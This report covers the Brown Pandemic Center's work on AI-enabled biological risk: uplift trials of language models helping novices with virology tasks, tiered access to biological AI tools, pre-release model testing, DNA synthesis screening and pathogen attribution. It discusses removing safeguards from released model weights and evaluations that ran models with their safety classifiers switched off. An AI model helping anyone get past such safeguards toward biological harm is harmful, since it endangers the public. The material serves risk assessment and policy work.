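# The Brown University Pandemic Center on AI-enabled biological risk

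## The Pandemic Center and the evidence that AI raises biological risk

The Pandemic Center is a research and policy group at Brown University's School of Public Health in Providence, Rhode Island. Its staff study how governments can prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks of infectious disease, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. The center officially opened on 12 October 2022. Its director, the epidemiologist Jennifer Nuzzo, told The Brown Daily Herald that COVID-19 prompted its creation (*School of Public Health launches Pandemic Center*, 2022). The center opened a Washington office in January 2024 to bring its staff closer to policymakers, according to the newspaper's *Pandemic Center opens Washington DC office* (2024).

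Nuzzo came to Brown from Johns Hopkins University, where she and her colleagues reported an unknown viral pneumonia in China on 2 January 2020. When the center opened, Beth Cameron, a senior adviser, had just been senior director for global health security on the White House National Security Council (Brown University School of Public Health, 2022). Wilmot James, also a senior adviser, is a former member of South Africa's parliament and shadow minister of health. He advises a G7-led program against biological threats in Africa.

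AI is a small part of the center's output. According to the center's *Impact Report 2025-2026*, staff publish the Tracking Report, a weekly newsletter on outbreaks with more than 12,000 subscribers. They also study early-warning systems in Brazil, Kenya, South Africa and Vietnam, press for cleaner indoor air, and campaign against research that could lead to "mirror" bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules that human immune systems might fail to recognize. The center's leaders brief members of Congress and their staff on subjects that include AI-enabled biological risk. Of about forty items on the center's *Publications* page, three mention AI in their title or summary: a framework for safer AI-enabled biotechnology, a report on deterring biological attacks, and an article on health security in Africa. Most of the rest deal with Ebola, measles, influenza, indoor air,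 climate and the financing of preparedness. The center's AI work also includes an exercise at the Munich Security Conference in 2024 and a yearly workshop for newcomers to biosecurity.

The center also plans to use AI for defense. Its planned platform, BINDER (Bringing Intelligence, Navigation, and Data for Emergency Response), would turn existing data, toolkits and playbooks into short summaries for state and local health officials in an emergency, and later for businesses and schools. Cameron leads the team.

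Nuzzo's letter at the front of the Impact Report is about the threat of attack. She calls the US measles outbreak a bellwether of the country's vulnerability and writes that biological weapons "look better than ever to our enemies". Her reasons are political: the global calculus has changed, governments have cut their public health agencies, and a weapon that makes people fear their neighbors suits an attack on a democracy. The letter does not mention AI. Elsewhere, the report names Cameron and James on most of the projects that involve AI.

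An argument based on weak public health holds regardless of what AI can do. Proposals for safeguards on AI itself also depend on the claim that AI makes an attack easier, and researchers have been trying to measure whether it does since 2023.

### Two routes to risk

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of AI tool. One is the large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that answers questions and carries out tasks, including scientific ones. The worry is that LLMs could let many more people use knowledge that few can use now. An LLM can explain a paper, draft a plan, or suggest why an experiment failed. Working out why an experiment failed takes what biologists call tacit knowledge, which people used to gain mainly by working in a lab.

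A biological design tool is an AI model trained on biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, that predicts or designs biological molecules. The worry about these tools is what someone who already has the skill could make with them. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, report that scientists have used such tools to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that sixteen of these viruses worked in the laboratory. No published study has yet taken a new human pathogen from AI design to experimental confirmation. A new sequence is also not necessarily dangerous, since a pathogen must replicate in its host, spread and evade immunity to cause large-scale harm.

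The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. The two routes are also starting to combine, because an LLM can now operate a design tool for a user who could not have run it alone. It is unclear how much this adds to the risk, and Bengio and colleagues found little research on it.

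Neither route produces a weapon on its own. A design is a computer file until someone turns it into DNA, often by ordering it from a company. Many proposals therefore center on DNA synthesis screening, in which makers of synthetic DNA check what sequence a customer orders and who the customer is. A person who has the DNA still needs equipment and regulated materials, and has to carry out long procedures correctly by hand.

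### From planning exercises to laboratory trials

Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system compared with working without it. Most tests of AI models do not measure uplift, because the model answers alone. Chan and colleagues report that the leading model scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory troubleshooting, while virologists answering within their own specialties scored 22.1%. These scores compare the model with experts, but they give little indication of what a beginner could do with its help. An uplift trial tests this by giving people a task and letting only some of them use the model.

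In an early classroom exercise in 2023, non-scientists got worrying information out of chatbots, but there was no comparison group to show how much they could have found with a search engine. RAND, an American research organization, added that comparison in a 2024 study. It randomly assigned 15 teams, playing attackers, to plan a biological attack with either the internet alone or the internet and an LLM. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study found no statistically significant difference in the viability of the plans (p = 0.64), using models as they were in summer 2023. OpenAI ran a similar comparison with 100 participants and found at most a mild, non-significant gain from its model GPT-4.

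*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) criticizes this first wave of studies. Every study that compared AI use with internet use had found an increase in risk that was not statistically significant, the methods were immature, and the same outside party had run most of the tests. Small studies of weak models could show neither that AI raised the risk nor that better models would leave it unchanged.

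In 2025 the results began to diverge. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic tested novices on harmless stand-ins for the steps of acquiring a biological weapon, and that those using a model without safeguards did substantially better than those with only the internet. The company released that model, Claude Opus 4, under stricter safeguards. However, such trials had often included only eight or ten participants, and they involved no laboratory work.

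*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help novices do laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience came to a site in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off, and 76 to use the internet alone. Each participant worked without a teacher or a written protocol on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The people who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in. Sentinel Bio, which also funds the Pandemic Center, paid for the trial together with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Neither had authority over the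 design.

Only four people in the LLM group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference well within chance (P = 0.759). In the LLM group, 68.8% succeeded at keeping cells alive and growing, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). A larger share of the LLM group also reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that an LLM made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling.

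The trial's low statistical power limits what can be concluded from the headline result. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without LLMs and 40.4% with them, but so few participants finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result does make a very large effect from the models of mid-2025 unlikely. The participants were also given a stocked laboratory and never had to join the separate tasks into one project, so the trial leaves out some of what a real attacker would find hardest.

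The results are quite different for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biosecurity-relevant questions and coding tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with LLMs were right a little over 17% of the time, and those with only the internet about 5%. The LLM users were therefore about three and a half times as accurate, which is a large effect. The paper's figure of "4.16 times more accurate" is an odds ratio, meaning that the odds of a right answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) were roughly four times as high. On three of the four question sets that experts had also answered, the assisted novices beat the experts. The models working alone often beat the assisted novices, which suggests that the novices were not using them as well as they could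 have. About 90% of the LLM users gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards.

The largest study of attack planning, a task somewhere between answering questions and doing laboratory work, is by Gupta and colleagues from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. They collected plans from 527 participants for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios, 139 of them biological. Some participants used only the internet, some used a pre-release model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Experts graded all the plans without knowing which had involved the model. The researchers counted uplift as material only if a score improved significantly, by at least a tenth of its scale, both for plans written from scratch and for revised ones. Only the radiological plans met that standard, and the biological plans showed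 the least uplift of the four.

The strictness of the rule may partly explain how this result fits with the finding that novices outscored experts. A model that helped people draft a plan but did little to improve a finished one would not pass. The tasks also differ, since a correct answer to a hard virology question need not improve a plan whose weak point is money or equipment. Chan and colleagues warn against comparing uplift figures across such different kinds of studies, and their warning applies here.

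The most recent figures come from a developer, Reflection. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices used either the company's own model, Beam, or an existing one, Kimi K3, to plan the reconstruction of a virus. Reflection wanted to know whether releasing Beam would add to the danger from models already available, so a finding of no difference would not show how either model compares with a search engine. The result was not statistically significant, and no one tried the plans in a laboratory.

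### What remains in dispute

Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that "substantial uncertainty" remained about how far AI raises the overall risk. They called the evidence on uplift mixed and asked for larger studies. The results of Hong and Zhang, which appeared later, added to the evidence, but it is still mixed. Policy writers have often been more definite. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) states that AI is fundamentally transforming the threat and that LLMs can give meaningful guidance throughout the engineering of a pathogen. The computer-based results support the claim about guidance. Hong and colleagues tested whether the guidance gets a beginner to a finished product, and could not show that it does.

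The sharpest disagreement is over tacit knowledge. The usual view is that novices are held back by a lack of hands-on skill, which they cannot get from reading text. The laboratory trial lent this some support, as both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single LLM. Chan and colleagues cite a later analysis that argues the barrier is overstated and that current frontier models can accurately guide a user through producing a live virus. Accurate guidance does not ensure that a novice who follows it will succeed. But one result of the laboratory trial supports the claim that the barrier is overstated. Specialists had thought that growing cells would be hard to learn without a mentor, but it turned out to be much easier than expected, and more than half the internet group managed it. Participants struggled far more with assembling DNA, where the models often gave them wrong sequences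 and wrong reagents. Those are errors of information, which a better model could plausibly correct. The trial used models that were more than a year old by late 2026.

Researchers also disagree about who gains. Hong, Zhang and Gupta all recruited novices or people with a little coursework, because developers' safety rules mostly concern novices. Chan and colleagues think people with basic university training may gain more than complete beginners, since they can ask better questions and spot bad answers. A state program's relative gain may be small but still matter more in absolute terms, because the program already has staff and laboratories. None of the three trials tested such groups.

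Trials can settle only so much, because law and ethics bar researchers from having volunteers build a weapon. Researchers use harmless stand-ins instead, and some results stay secret. Developers have therefore acted without proof. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices, and Google DeepMind added protections after one of its models set off an early warning in the company's testing. A larger laboratory trial with current models would narrow the dispute most. Reflection reports that it is in the early stages of wet-lab trials for more capable models.

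## Building safeguards into AI-enabled biotechnology

Cameron and James called for safeguards on biological AI tools well before any laboratory trial had reported results. They wanted developers to build protections in from the start, an approach called biosecurity by design. Others share the idea. *The Rapidly Expanding Need for Biosecurity by Design* contrasts it with traditional policy, which mostly tries to keep dangerous tools and materials away from people who might misuse them.

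### The Munich exercise

In February 2024 the center took the idea to the Munich Security Conference, a yearly meeting of political and defense leaders. It had worked with the magazine Foreign Policy and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, on an exercise called "Biosecuring Against 'Smart' Pandemics". Cameron and James were advisers. According to the Brown Pandemic Center's *Munich Security Conference* (2024), the exercise was meant to speed up work on the 100 Days Mission, the international aim of having tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. It also aimed to explore how to prevent accidental and deliberate misuse of AI in vaccine design. Only invited health and biosecurity experts could attend, and the organizers promised a report afterwards.

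James argued that designers of AI-enabled biotechnology should have biosecurity and biosafety "top of mind", and that the security community also had to work against criminals and terrorists who might use the technology. Cameron argued in part that the 100 Days Mission, which would need a great deal of innovation, was a chance to fund safety and security as part of biological design.

FP Analytics, the research division of *Foreign Policy* magazine, published *Fighting 'Smart' Pandemics* in April 2024 with CEPI's support. The report does not mention Brown. In the simulation it describes, twenty-four senior figures from security, health and technology played governments, international bodies and two invented industry coalitions. In the first half, set in December 2025, a new respiratory virus killed a fifth of the people it infected. The players looked for vaccines and protective equipment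 while false rumors spread about vaccines designed with AI. In the second half, set in July 2026, a vaccine had slowed the pandemic and a terrorist group said it had made the virus. The group had recruited scientists, stolen equipment from a high-security laboratory and used AI tools.

That news turned the discussion from supplies to weapons investigations and laboratory security. The team playing the AI industry said companies should regulate themselves because they understood their tools best. The team playing the World Health Organization (WHO) wanted preventive regulation. The organizers had written AI's role into the script, so the exercise explored how leaders might react to such an attack but gave no evidence of how likely one is.

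FP Analytics drew six recommendations from the day: use AI for detection and vaccines, govern risky technologies better, counter disinformation, set laboratory standards, widen access to medical supplies, and keep spending on biodefense between emergencies. Participants also thought screening DNA orders was urgent. None of this explains how a developer would build safeguards into a tool. Writing for CEPI, where he directs biosecurity, Hebbeler took up the recommendations on partnerships, laboratory standards and steady investment in *Bringing the 100 Days Mission to the Munich Security Conference*. A year later the center, CEPI and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, endorsed a declaration asking for biosecurity to be part of biotechnology development everywhere (Brown Pandemic Center, 2025).

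### Three projects meant to serve science and security

*Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology* (Aveggio, Carter and colleagues, 2026), published in Frontiers in Microbiology on 18 May, makes a more detailed proposal. Cameron is the only one of the five authors at Brown. The others are from RAND, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and Science Policy Consulting.

Aveggio and colleagues look for projects in which the same infrastructure serves both science and security. They call the usual framing of security as a trade-off with science overly simplistic. Each project must solve a problem that researchers already have, include security features from the outset, tier its controls so that the strictest apply only to the riskiest material, and bring scientists together with security specialists. They then apply these four conditions to data, record-keeping and testing.

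Biological AI models need large amounts of accurate, laboratory-tested data, which are scarce. Aveggio and colleagues think this scarcity may currently limit the chance of an AI tool producing an agent of existential concern. Better data would help people who develop vaccines and detection systems, but would also weaken this accidental protection. The team therefore proposes keeping low-risk data open and restricting riskier datasets to users with a legitimate purpose. Some data could stay with their owners in a federated network, where a model can learn from several collections without pooling them. Researchers would get more data with better labels, and funders and publishers would set the rules for access. Chan and colleagues describe a parallel proposal for "Biosecurity Data Levels", with controls that increase with a dataset's potential for misuse.

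CEPI is already trying something like this. Carter and Olsen, in *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, describe a planned AI platform for vaccine development that will apply stricter checks when users request riskier data or tools. CEPI needs access controls anyway to protect clinical records, human genomes and companies' proprietary designs, so the biosecurity checks can use the same contracts. This is probably the best practical illustration of the paper's claim, although technical development of the platform had only just begun when Carter and Olsen wrote. CEPI is developing the safeguards with the philanthropy Sentinel Bio.

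The second project is metadata tracking. Suppose a researcher uses a biological design tool to create a new enzyme. The tool attaches a record to the design that lists the model version, the time, the operations performed and what the researcher entered. Months later, a colleague who wants to reproduce the work can see where the design came from. At present that can be hard to reconstruct, because laboratories keep retraining and adjusting their tools. When the researcher orders the DNA, the supplier may not recognize a sequence unlike anything in nature, but the record gives some indication of what the researcher was trying to make. If someone later causes harm with a design, the police can use its record to try to trace where it came from.

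The security benefit comes from a record that scientists have their own reasons to keep. Low-risk tools would need only a minimal record, while riskier tools would also verify the user and document the purpose. Developing a common standard would cost money and using it would take time, so Aveggio and colleagues want funders and research institutions to support the laboratories that adopt it. A person planning harm would want to delete or falsify the record, and suppliers would need a policy for orders without one.

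The idea has some outside support. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) compared many proposed safeguards by feasibility and likely impact. Its seven priorities include screening metadata and audit logs before DNA synthesis, but not tiered data access or benchmarking. The paper came out four months before the framework, so it supports the measure but not the framework.

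The last project is capability benchmarking, which gives different biological tools the same tests so their results can be compared. Laboratory testing is expensive, and many developers cannot do it. Computer tests based on laboratory-validated data would help researchers choose a tool, help developers improve their tools, and let security officials anticipate dangerous capabilities. An attacker could also use the scores to choose a tool, so Aveggio and colleagues would publish general results and restrict sensitive ones to vetted people. They expect developers, evaluators and drug companies to build the tests together, but do not say who would pay for them.

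The Pandemic Center looks mainly to research funders to support all this work. It says they should make security features a condition of grants and include biosecurity staff, computing and reagents in the main budget. It also suggests prizes and long-term commitments from donors and investors, but gives no cost estimates.

The three projects that the paper calls case studies are proposals, and nobody has yet measured whether they speed up research or reduce misuse. The safeguards would still burden some researchers. A scientist who fails the check for a restricted dataset can't use it, and a small laboratory has to spend time filling in the records. The paper does show that this burden can be lighter than people assume when scientists want the same infrastructure for their own reasons. The paper seems to have drawn no published citations, endorsements or criticism in its first six months.

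### The guidance for funders

To impose conditions, funders need a way to decide which projects are risky, and NTI's *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity & Biosafety Risks* (2026) offers one. The center lists the guidance among its publications, but NTI led the work. Cameron was one of six outside contributors, who do not necessarily agree with every part of it.

Funders use the guidance only after they have shortlisted proposals on scientific merit. They begin with a screen that takes minutes, according to NTI's *Risky Business*. They check whether the project involves a pathogen known to cause epidemics or pandemics, a change that could make an agent more harmful on a large scale, or an agent whose risk is unknown. Projects that involve none of these go through ordinary review.

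The funder assesses in detail any proposal that raises one of these concerns, estimating how likely and how severe the harm could be based on the planned procedures, the safety staff's experience and the institution's record. If the research could cause widespread harm to people, the applicant must show that the work will be safe and secure, that measures are in place to minimize the remaining risk, that the research should soon bring substantial public health benefits that reach people fairly, and that no safer research would serve the same ends. Funders are also supposed to consider whether the same money would do as much good elsewhere, for instance in developing a vaccine.

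If the funder still wants to proceed, it considers how to reduce the risk. It checks the laboratory against international standards, asks whether a qualified biosafety officer has reviewed the project, and reviews the plans for security and for handling sensitive results before publication. If any safeguard is missing, the funder can help pay for it or decline the proposal. Researchers also need a plan to pause work and alert the funder if they get an unexpected and dangerous result.

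The guidance covers very little AI work, and AI design projects fall outside it whether or not they include laboratory work. NTI excludes AI-enabled biological design that could lead to physical products such as engineered organisms, and says a separate framework for it is forthcoming. For projects done entirely on a computer, the rapid screen refers funders to other guidelines. The only notable outside coverage, HSToday's *Nuclear Threat Initiative Issues Guidance for Funders* (2026), describes the steps without assessing them and discloses that AI helped to produce the article.

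CEPI's own procedure fills part of this gap. In a template for projects that develop AI tools, CEPI (2026) asks applicants to score how much the tool could help an expert cause harm, how far it would lower the barrier for a non-expert, and how independently it operates. Applicants who plan to release a tool as open source must justify doing so. CEPI reviews the applicants' scores and can reject the project, require an outside evaluation or insist on restricted access. It may also pay for the safeguards. CEPI's rules apply to a fair amount of research, since CEPI (2024) put its portfolio at about $3.1 billion in more than 50 countries.

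### Whether safeguards survive open release

The most serious technical objection to biosecurity by design is that many biologists publish their models in full. Aveggio and colleagues accept much of this objection and warn that releasing a highly capable tool without safeguards could be irreversible. A release with safeguards may not be much better, because the developer cannot recall the copies if users remove the safeguards. Carter, the framework's second author, discusses the problem at greater length in a report for NTI written with Butchello, *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026). They explain that anyone who has a model's code and its weights, the numbers it learned in training, can remove its built-in protections. These include the software that records metadata, so the enzyme designer's trail would last only as long as users chose to keep it.

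Their answer is to stop releasing the riskier tools in full. A developer can instead host a model and let people use it through an interface, which keeps the weights out of users' hands and allows the developer to watch for suspicious requests. Who gets access depends on the tool's risk level:

| Risk level of the tool | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an interface |
|---|---|---|
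| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to use it |

Carter and Butchello point out that a hosted model may reach more scientists than a downloadable one, which is of little use to people without the computers or skill to run it. But hosting a model and checking its users cost money that academic developers often lack. Checks on legitimacy also tend to favor established institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. And many journals and funders require authors to publish their data and tools, so a cautious developer may have to negotiate for permission to withhold something.

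The scheme is voluntary and comes late for tools already in circulation, very few of which have any safeguards. Ratings may also become outdated, because a general model could deserve a low rating when its developer shares it and a higher one after someone trains it further on pathogen data. Licenses can forbid such training, but they are hard to enforce once the model has been downloaded.

*Toward relational biosecurity* (2026) argues that safeguards on single components can miss risks that arise when people connect several systems. CEPI's platform may include an autonomous agent to watch the whole system for such risks. Carter and Olsen expect the details to change as the technology develops.

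### Whether funders can reach private money

Grant conditions apply only to those who seek the grant. SIPRI (2023), a Stockholm peace research institute, observed that biosecurity rules cover universities and the public sector reasonably well but do not fully cover private companies. NTI's *International Bio Funders Compact* is meant to extend these rules by agreement. Its signatories promise to review projects' risks before funding them and to check compliance afterwards. NTI says that private funders and investors often have few safeguards or none, yet it lists only three signatories: CEPI, the Global Health Security Fund and Sentinel Bio. These are not the investors that most need persuading. CEPI helped launch the compact, and Sentinel Bio, one of the Pandemic Center's funders, also paid for Carter and Butchello's report.

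Aveggio and colleagues rely on incentives here too, hoping that major investors will announce their support for secure design. Some companies already restrict their tools. Carter and Butchello cite Google DeepMind, which lets anyone use a version of its protein-structure model AlphaFold 3 through an interface but gives the weights only to academic and other noncommercial users. Such decisions are partly commercial, and a company could drop the restriction if its interests changed.

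Government funding gives more leverage, but it also has limits. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued in July 2026, bars federal funding for the most dangerous experiments. Institutions that receive federal life-sciences funding must also report such work when someone else pays for it. Those that receive none are only "strongly encouraged" to follow equivalent procedures, although refusing may count against them if they later apply for it. The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even the design of new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. The restrictions apply once a researcher proposes to make the design in a laboratory. Stopping privately funded work of this kind would require legislation, and the government has left that question to an interagency working group.

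## Model testing, DNA screening and attribution in the 2026 deterrence report

In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) ask Congress for much of that legislation. The Pandemic Center lists the report among its publications, but Harvard's Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs published it in August 2026. Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, who led the work, was previously the president's homeland security adviser.

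Two of the fifteen authors have ties to Brown. Cameron wrote on global cooperation and on attribution, which means finding out where an outbreak came from and whether it is natural, accidental or deliberate. Ashish Jha, dean of Brown's School of Public Health until the end of 2025, wrote on detection. The proposals on AI models and DNA orders came from the wider team, which Cameron and Jha also advised.

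### How resilience is meant to deter

Governments have usually tried to deter attacks by denial, which means keeping an adversary from getting a weapon or achieving anything with it, or by punishment, which means threatening to retaliate. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues think neither is enough against biological weapons. Retaliation requires identifying the attacker, who may hope to pass off the release as a natural outbreak. Denial is harder than with nuclear weapons, which governments develop in secret programs, because private companies lead in biology and the same tools produce medicines. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also think the merging of biology, AI, bioengineering and digital infrastructure, which they call "bioconvergence", favors the attacker, because a pathogen copies itself while defenders have to protect everyone.

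The report's alternative is deterrence by resilience, which means discouraging biological attacks by making them less likely to succeed, spread or bring an advantage. A government would have less to gain and more to risk from a covert release if the target could notice it within days, trace the source and quickly have treatments ready. The report calls for the United States to invest in prevention, detection, attribution, readiness, response and recovery together, so that each makes up for failures in the others.

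This is less of a break with older thinking than the name suggests. The report's definition of denial already includes stopping an adversary from achieving its aims, and a population that recovers quickly does that. The theory works best against an attacker who weighs gains against losses. According to the report, biological weapons appeal mainly to people driven by ideology, geopolitics or a wish for mass destruction. Someone with the last of these motives may not care how fast the country recovers. Resilience would still save lives in that case, which is probably the better argument for it.

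Jha's subject is detection. BioWatch, the main federal system for detecting an airborne biological attack, has about 600 air collectors in more than thirty jurisdictions. It takes 12 to 36 hours to give a result and looks only for known agents, so it played no part in detecting COVID-19. Wastewater testing did better, because it could pick up the virus four to seven days before clinical cases rose. The report therefore calls for continuous national monitoring that reads all the genetic material in a sample and uses AI to flag anything unusual. A dedicated trust fund would pay for it between emergencies.

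### Testing AI models before release

The argument for regulating AI developers is economic. Companies pay for cybersecurity partly because they are the ones attacked, but if a model helped someone start an epidemic, the public would bear nearly all the harm. A company that spends money on biological safeguards therefore takes on a cost its competitors can avoid.

AI companies currently set their own rules. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that ties dangerous capabilities to stronger safeguards. But no outside party is required to confirm that a model is below a capability threshold, and a company can change its framework. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues cite Anthropic, which in early 2026 dropped commitments to pause in favor of reporting and planned risk reduction.

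Under the proposed federal scheme, binding duties would begin when a model crossed thresholds, set by a regulator, for computing power and for capability in biological design, synthesis or other research open to misuse. The regulator could also cover a model below the general computing threshold because of its biological abilities or training data. This matters for biological design tools because even small ones can be dangerous.

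Before releasing such a model, the developer would have to test whether it could help someone cause biological or chemical harm. The biological tests would check whether the model can give workable laboratory instructions, make up for a non-expert's lack of hands-on skill, make an agent more harmful, or help a user get around existing controls. The developer would keep the results, test again after each major update, and publish its thresholds and safeguards. The regulator could audit the work.

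After releasing a model, the developer would monitor it for misuse and quickly report serious incidents, such as signs of malicious use, a failed safeguard, unauthorized access to a sensitive model, or the discovery of a dangerous capability. Cloud providers and some research institutions would also have to report incidents. The regulator would keep the reports in a secure database and send Congress anonymized lessons from them.

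The report lists what evaluations should measure but doesn't specify what result should delay or stop a release. Deciding what counts as a failed test would be difficult. Developers release models too often to run a laboratory trial of each one's uplift, meaning whether it makes up for a novice's lack of hands-on skill. They would probably rely on written tests, which reveal little about what a beginner could do at the bench.

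The report is also unclear about who the regulator would be. Chapter 3 recommends that Congress give the new powers to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute. CAISI now assesses models only when developers agree. The same recommendation in Appendix 1 begins "In the absence of a newly created entity", which makes CAISI the fallback. Whichever body Congress chose could fine companies and refer cases to other regulators. It would also be free to hire quickly and set pay individually, because it would compete with AI companies for staff.

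The report pairs these duties with rewards. A company would have to meet a basic safety standard to receive federal contracts, grants, cloud credits or research partnerships. The government could start using its purchasing power this way without a new law. Companies that went further could get tax credits, preference in procurement, some protection from lawsuits and priority access to federal testing facilities. To qualify, they would have to show evidence such as independent audits or thorough attempts to break their own safeguards. Private auditors would help companies earn these benefits, but the government would still set and enforce the rules.

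For biological design tools, the 2026 deterrence report largely adopts the tiered access that Carter and Butchello proposed for NTI. It adds a federal platform to host the tools, which would help academic developers who cannot afford to run their own.

### Following a DNA order

DNA synthesis screening is a later safeguard that could stop a dangerous design even if the AI model that produced it had passed every test. American suppliers have no general legal duty to screen domestic orders, but many voluntarily follow an industry protocol or federal guidance and compare each order with lists of known pathogens and toxins.

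When the researcher who designed a new enzyme with an AI tool orders the DNA, a supplier that follows the industry protocol compares the sequence with its list. Because the enzyme is new, nothing matches, and no person reviews the sequence. This is the right outcome for a harmless enzyme, but a harmful design that resembled nothing on the list would get through in the same way.

Under the proposal, the supplier would first verify who the researcher is, as a bank does with a new client. This would apply to all orders above a set threshold, whoever paid for the research. Software would then predict what the sequence does, whether or not it resembles anything known. If the prediction raised no concern, the supplier would make the DNA. Otherwise, someone would presumably ask the researcher about its purpose before deciding whether to fill, refuse or report the order, though the report does not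 describe this step in detail. A metadata record of the kind Cameron and her co-authors proposed in May would be useful at this step.

The researcher could avoid the supplier by using a benchtop synthesizer, a machine that makes DNA in the user's own laboratory. Current export rules cover only the more capable machines and do not apply to domestic sales. The executive summary calls for checks on the machines' customers and built-in controls that block sequences of concern. The detailed recommendation is more cautious and extends the customer checks as newer machines become capable enough to matter.

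Checking by function depends on software that is still in development, partly through a research program of the US intelligence agencies. Errors in the software would delay legitimate work or let dangerous orders through. Screening will take up a growing share of suppliers' budgets as DNA gets cheaper, so the report suggests tax refunds or subsidies. It also proposes restricting imports from foreign suppliers that do not meet equivalent standards, to keep customers from avoiding screening by buying abroad.

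They would also change the federal program that controls listed pathogens and toxins. It is a crime to possess a listed agent without authorization, but not to develop a new, unlisted pathogen. Defining the list by function would let prosecutors act in both cases.

### Cameron's case for attribution

Investigators have been slow to trace past incidents. It took nearly twenty years to establish that the 1979 outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk came from a laboratory accident. The FBI took until 2008 to name a culprit for the 2001 letter attacks, and the origin of COVID-19 is still in dispute. Cameron argues that a country able to trace incidents quickly would deter attacks, because a potential attacker could not count on staying hidden. Quick tracing would also help doctors, since knowing how someone made a pathogen can guide treatment.

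The method relies on differences in which DNA parts laboratories prefer and how they join them. These choices leave patterns in the finished sequence. Some laboratories also add a deliberate mark to identify their work. An AI system can learn to associate such patterns with particular laboratories. In a 2020 competition, a machine-learning system correctly identified the source laboratory for 81.9% of engineered plasmids, small circles of DNA that biologists routinely use.

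That figure is a poor guide to how well attribution would work after a real attack. Such a system can identify only laboratories whose work was in its training data, which came mostly from a public collection of plasmids. Laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens are largely missing from it. Cameron's chapter estimates that covering them would take ten to a hundred times as much data, held under strict controls because the collection could be misused. A terrorist group with no published work would not be in the data, although its methods or purchases might still provide leads. It is also unclear whether anyone can trace a pathogen designed entirely by AI, or whether AI will help attackers remove the patterns used for attribution.

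Cameron sees these gaps as a reason to start now. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, created Finding Engineering-Linked Indicators (FELIX), a program to detect engineered DNA and match it to a laboratory. FELIX showed that the idea can work, but the government does not use it regularly. Cameron wants Congress to pay for a permanent operation built on FELIX and its successors. It would keep a national library of engineering patterns from laboratories known to work with dangerous pathogens, develop tools to recognize AI-generated agents, and compare its results with intelligence and police records.

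Besides software, investigators need early samples and a record of what normally circulates. Without these, they may mistake a gap in the data for something suspicious. In 2025 the federal health department withdrew $11.4 billion from state and local public health, including $8.9 billion in grants linked to disease monitoring and laboratories. A court ordered the department to reinstate the grants for the 23 states that sued and the District of Columbia while the case continued. Agencies also compete for samples, because police want to preserve them as evidence and health officials want to share them. A federal protocol brings both sides together, but no single official is in charge of it. Cameron would put a senior White House official in charge and require regular exercises.

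Other countries hold many of the samples and much of the data. Cameron argues that the US withdrawal from the WHO and the loss of American health staff abroad have made both harder to get. She also wants to strengthen the UN Secretary-General's mechanism for investigating alleged chemical and biological attacks. The UN has used it three times to investigate alleged chemical attacks, but never for an alleged biological one.

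Cameron's chapter is slightly at odds with the report's main theory. According to the introduction, resilience can discourage an attack even when nobody can identify the attacker. Cameron writes that a country unable to trace a pathogen cannot impose meaningful consequences, which is an argument for deterrence by punishment. The two approaches can work together, but her plan depends on a government being willing to act on what its scientists find.

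### Other proposals for the same problems

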